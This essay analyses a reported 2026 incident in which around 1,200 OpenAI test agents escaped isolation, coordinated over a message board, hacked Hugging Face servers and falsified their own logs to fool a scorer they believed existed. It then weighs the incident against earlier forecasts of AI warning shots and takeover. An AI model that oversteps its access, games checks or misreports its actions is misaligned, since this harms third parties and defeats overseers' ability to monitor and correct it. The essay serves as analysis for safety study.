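By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent took part among the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Some agents assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. At least one refused to join because it recognised the attack as malicious.

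A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day. OpenAI did not notice anything suspicious until 19 July.

### Damage and repair

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its system and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and attacked one other company's service. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets, and has rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords.

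Press reports made the attack sound larger than it was. The Swedish news report *AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*, from Dagens PS, gives a figure of 17,000 attacks. That figure probably comes from the timeline Hugging Face reconstructed, whose roughly 17,600 logged events were steps in a single intrusion.

Nobody died, and neither company seems to have published an estimate of the cost. The breach is therefore far below Bensinger's threshold of about 300 deaths, and even further below Carlsmith's trillion dollars. But the agents could have done much more damage, because they had gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code.

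### Cheating a scorer that did not exist

At first, people thought the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test answers. Fortune (2026) reported this in July, and added that an employee who had worked on Hugging Face's own analysis thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says it took them less than four hours to find a method that produced the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so they could fool it.

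OpenAI had never set up such a check. Any of the agents could have passed by handing in the flag it already had.

At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' records showed an interest in falsifying those records. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The investigators found only small trials that were easy to spot, though they could not rule out better fakes. The agents always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, but people would have been reading the same records.

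The agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, which the models write out as text before they act. From this text, the investigators learned the motive and that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Written reasoning is good evidence of why a model acted, but it is not conclusive. In 2021, Tallinn could not picture how a system would go from plotting openly to hiding its thoughts. These agents were somewhere in between, because they tried to hide their actions but reasoned openly about doing so.

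### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and they had to use AI to read most of this material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

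OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the outside reviewers' report, although the reviewers say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. They admit that in some of their editing decisions they considered the need to keep companies willing to invite outsiders in.

The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also did not examine what happened after 13 July, when agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems. Their report gives a good account of what the agents did and why, but it provides little basis for forecasting whether a more capable model would do the same.

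### The warnings in May and June

The breach itself had precursors, which OpenAI's report describes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises them as signs that the company "missed and failed to act on".

On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to get onto the internet and failed. Within a week, other agents were leaving notes for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They fixed the known weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents had a new message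 board and a new way out.

OpenAI had repaired its security but done nothing about the agents' tendency to look for gaps in it. This supports Gwern's claim that people treat precursors as minor bugs and patch them, although a failed security patch doesn't show that retraining the agents would have failed too. OpenAI says the message board's significance was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for handling such incidents, so they may have failed to recognize the warning rather than explained it away.

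The delay may also have made the problem worse. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents had the earlier message board and unintended internet access. The model may have learned during that training that both were useful.

Platformer quotes a Reuters report of other odd behaviour, including an agent that left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to the breach.

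### Neither an accident nor a patient adversary

The breach has some features of an accident. Nobody meant to set impossible tasks, and the agents had no wish to harm Hugging Face. But the agents knowingly broke a rule and falsified the record of what they did, which a system making an accidental error doesn't do.

The agents also did not behave like the adversary in Bostrom's treacherous turn. They showed no sign of waiting until they were strong enough to win. Most were only trying to get a passing mark, and they left tens of thousands of messages that people could later read.

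Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which systems corrupt the measures used to reward them, is the closest description of the breach from before 2026. The agents' behaviour also shows why he saw no sharp line between such systems and ones that seek influence. To get a passing mark on an impossible task, the agents sought passwords, administrator control and the ability to rewrite records, which an AI planning a takeover would also want.

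Whether the breach was a precursor depends, as it did with Bing Chat, on what would cause a decisive failure. If humanity loses control because AI systems learn to defeat every check on their work, the breach was a clear early case. It is a weaker precursor of a treacherous turn, because the agents were willing to deceive but lacked patience.

### Whether it was a warning shot

Officials took notice of the breach. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called the attack "clearly one of the most important things to happen this year", according to The Peak.

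OpenAI also gave up development time. It announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused work on its most capable models after another agent got round its internet restrictions. These pauses show that the company recognised a serious problem, though it may just have needed the time for repairs.

It is less clear that the breach changed many minds about decisive failure. Nobody seems to have checked whether it persuaded more than half of the sceptics, which Kokotajlo's definition requires. Most of the people who expressed alarm had been worried for years. Newport, a computer scientist, collected alarmed headlines from July, including one from the Associated Press that called the breach a "told-you-so moment". *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers in reducing AI risk, calls the breach a warning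 shot that caused international concern but still hasn't had the attention it deserves.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, and asks why it had an effect when earlier events did not. One plausible reason is that it had a victim outside the laboratory, Hugging Face, which had to rebuild its servers. It is easier to treat lies told to researchers as an experiment.

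### "They just didn't do the basics"

Critics mainly complain that people blamed the AI for a failure of engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in interview remarks published by the AI Now Institute that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She said that OpenAI benefits from the idea that its models have "autonomy or intent where it doesn't exist", because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. Klonick (2026) similarly argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong remedies. Nguyen and colleagues warn that talk of rogue agents can obstruct the official inquiries, because investigators who focus on the models may overlook the managers.

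In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) writes that the agents "were not properly restricted" and followed a logical path to an outside server. He points out that Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report can't show how much OpenAI is to blame. The record of May and June supports this criticism.

He goes too far when he writes that the agents were coordinating "as they were instructed to do". OpenAI meant to isolate them, and they were instructed to use only the intended flaw. His view has some basis, because one OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, but nobody had asked them to do it here.

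Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) summarises an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that reached a similar conclusion. According to Townhall, OpenAI's engineers watched a model exploit a weakness and chose not to intervene. This seems to refer to the decision of 27 June, two weeks before the attack, since OpenAI says it noticed nothing suspicious during the attack. Townhall also objects that the 1,200 agents were one model run 1,200 times. That is nearly right, but it isn't reassuring, because Hubinger argued in 2020 that copies of one model would go wrong together.

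Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. In a secure test, 1,200 agents would have looked for a way to cheat and found none, and few people outside OpenAI would have heard about it. The critics are therefore right about what caused the damage, but they don't explain the agents' behaviour. Their argument also affects the forecasts, because if visible disasters happen mainly where developers are careless, careful developers will produce fewer of them whether or not their models have the right aims. Christiano allowed for this in 2019.

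### Growing danger, with or without growing disasters

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, gave the clearest statement of the opposing view. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, he asked, "what should we expect for future, much more powerful models?" if nobody could contain this one. According to Dagens PS, he thinks the breach did real harm that nobody intended, and that society doesn't yet know how to build such agents safely. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the agents' messages evidence of "a whole emergent AI society", a remark Higgins quotes to criticise. In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Haggstrom called the breach the clearest warning shot so far.

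All three expect more powerful AI to be more dangerous, but none of them predicts in these remarks that the next public disaster will be bigger, or that several will come before a decisive one. Their remarks are also consistent with the view that the danger will grow without visible incidents.

Cotra combined the two ideas. The Peak quotes her as calling the breach "far more severe than previous publicly documented misalignment incidents". She compared it with the typical case of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test so its own work would pass. But she doubted that people would get another warning this clear while they could still act on it, because later agents could better hide what they had done and companies could cover up the signs. This is close to the quiet period Christiano forecast in 2020.

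The July agents were below both levels Greenblatt described in 2025, since they could neither hide reliably nor take over. Investigators still needed three visits and an enormous amount of AI-assisted reading to work out what the agents had done. One investigator wrote, in a thread archived by The Code, that understanding such incidents is hard and "looks like it is going to get harder".

### Soares's comment, and the missing reply from MIRI

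In July, Soares called the breach worrying. According to Dagens PS, he thinks the AI in some sense knew its makers had not intended the breach and didn't care. The investigators' August report supported him, describing agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds and went ahead.

His comment also fits Yudkowsky's view that competence carries over to new situations more reliably than good behaviour does. Shah expected deception too but thought researchers might be able to fix it, so the comment doesn't count against him. The breach is too recent to show whether they can.

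Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that the world had shrugged off earlier warning signs. The view that people will patch this fault and forget it is an inference from that. The official inquiries are a stronger response than the one they described. But an inquiry into a company's security could end with a fine and better firewalls, and Yudkowsky and Soares would count that as the wrong lesson.

### Who had forecast what

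Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an open secret that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. Claims like hers are easier to check when the forecasts have dates.

| Feature of the breach | Forecast before 2026 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| AI does something comparable to a crime without trying to take over the world | Shah, 2020, who gave this 90 per cent; Christiano, 2020 | Well, though it probably came earlier than Shah's conditions assumed |
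| Systems corrupt the measure by which people judge them | Christiano, 2019 | Very well |
| Copies of a model cooperate easily, even at a cost to themselves | Hubinger, 2020; Shah had doubts | Well |
| Deceptive systems do no obvious harm until it is too late | Hubinger, 2020 | Poorly, though he was describing deployed systems and these were under test |
| Systems scheme in plain view before they learn to hide it | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Well, except that he thought it might harm nobody outside the laboratory |
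| Developers notice early signs and carry on | Yudkowsky, 2021; Gwern, 2024 | Well for May to July, less well from August |
| Harm spreads only as fast as people adopt AI products | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Poorly, since the main model had no customers |

Hubinger has the most mixed record. He was right that copies of a model would work together, which Shah had questioned, but he expected this to make an early, visible failure less likely. In July, cooperation made the failure much bigger, because the agents had no long-term plan to protect and so no reason to hold back.

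The breach still shouldn't much change anyone's confidence in the main positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast of growing disasters implied a 70 per cent chance of some event like this by the end of 2026, that Yudkowsky and Soares's "maybe" implied 50 per cent, and that the view of AI as a normal technology implied 40 per cent. Someone who started by giving the three equal weight would now give them 44, 31 and 25 per cent. If the second forecast had instead been a flat prediction that misaligned AI would harm nobody outside a laboratory before the catastrophe, with a 10 per cent chance of such an event, its weight would have fallen from 33 to 8 per cent. The breach is strong evidence only against that flat prediction, which Yudkowsky and Soares did not make in 2025.

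The 700 agents also shouldn't count as 700 separate pieces of evidence, because nearly all of them ran on one model, faced the same kind of task and read one another's messages. They show how that model behaved in one unusual situation.

### Stated changes of mind

As of early November 2026, none of Christiano, Shah, Kokotajlo, Hubinger, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger seems to have published, in response to the breach, a new estimate of the probability of smaller disasters, though any of them may have commented on the breach in passing.

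Cotra comes closest to being an exception. She began the investigation expecting to find a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. Afterwards, she wrote that the breach felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also forecast that within six months, leading AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thought the operation could spread as the company handed more of its work to AI, until the agents controlled the development of their successors.

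The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further, writing in a passage quoted by The Peak that the public evidence is "totally consistent" with agents having already set up such an operation after 12 July. That is a weak claim, because the outside investigators did not examine the later part of the break-in at OpenAI, so the public evidence rules out little about what happened then.

Cotra's forecast runs to about the end of February 2027. It will be hard to score, because she predicted an ability that agents might have without using it. If a company finds a hidden operation and shuts it down, she will have been right about the ability, and people will have a more serious precursor to study than the one in July. If no company reports one, either the agents could not run a hidden operation, did not try, or ran one without being caught.
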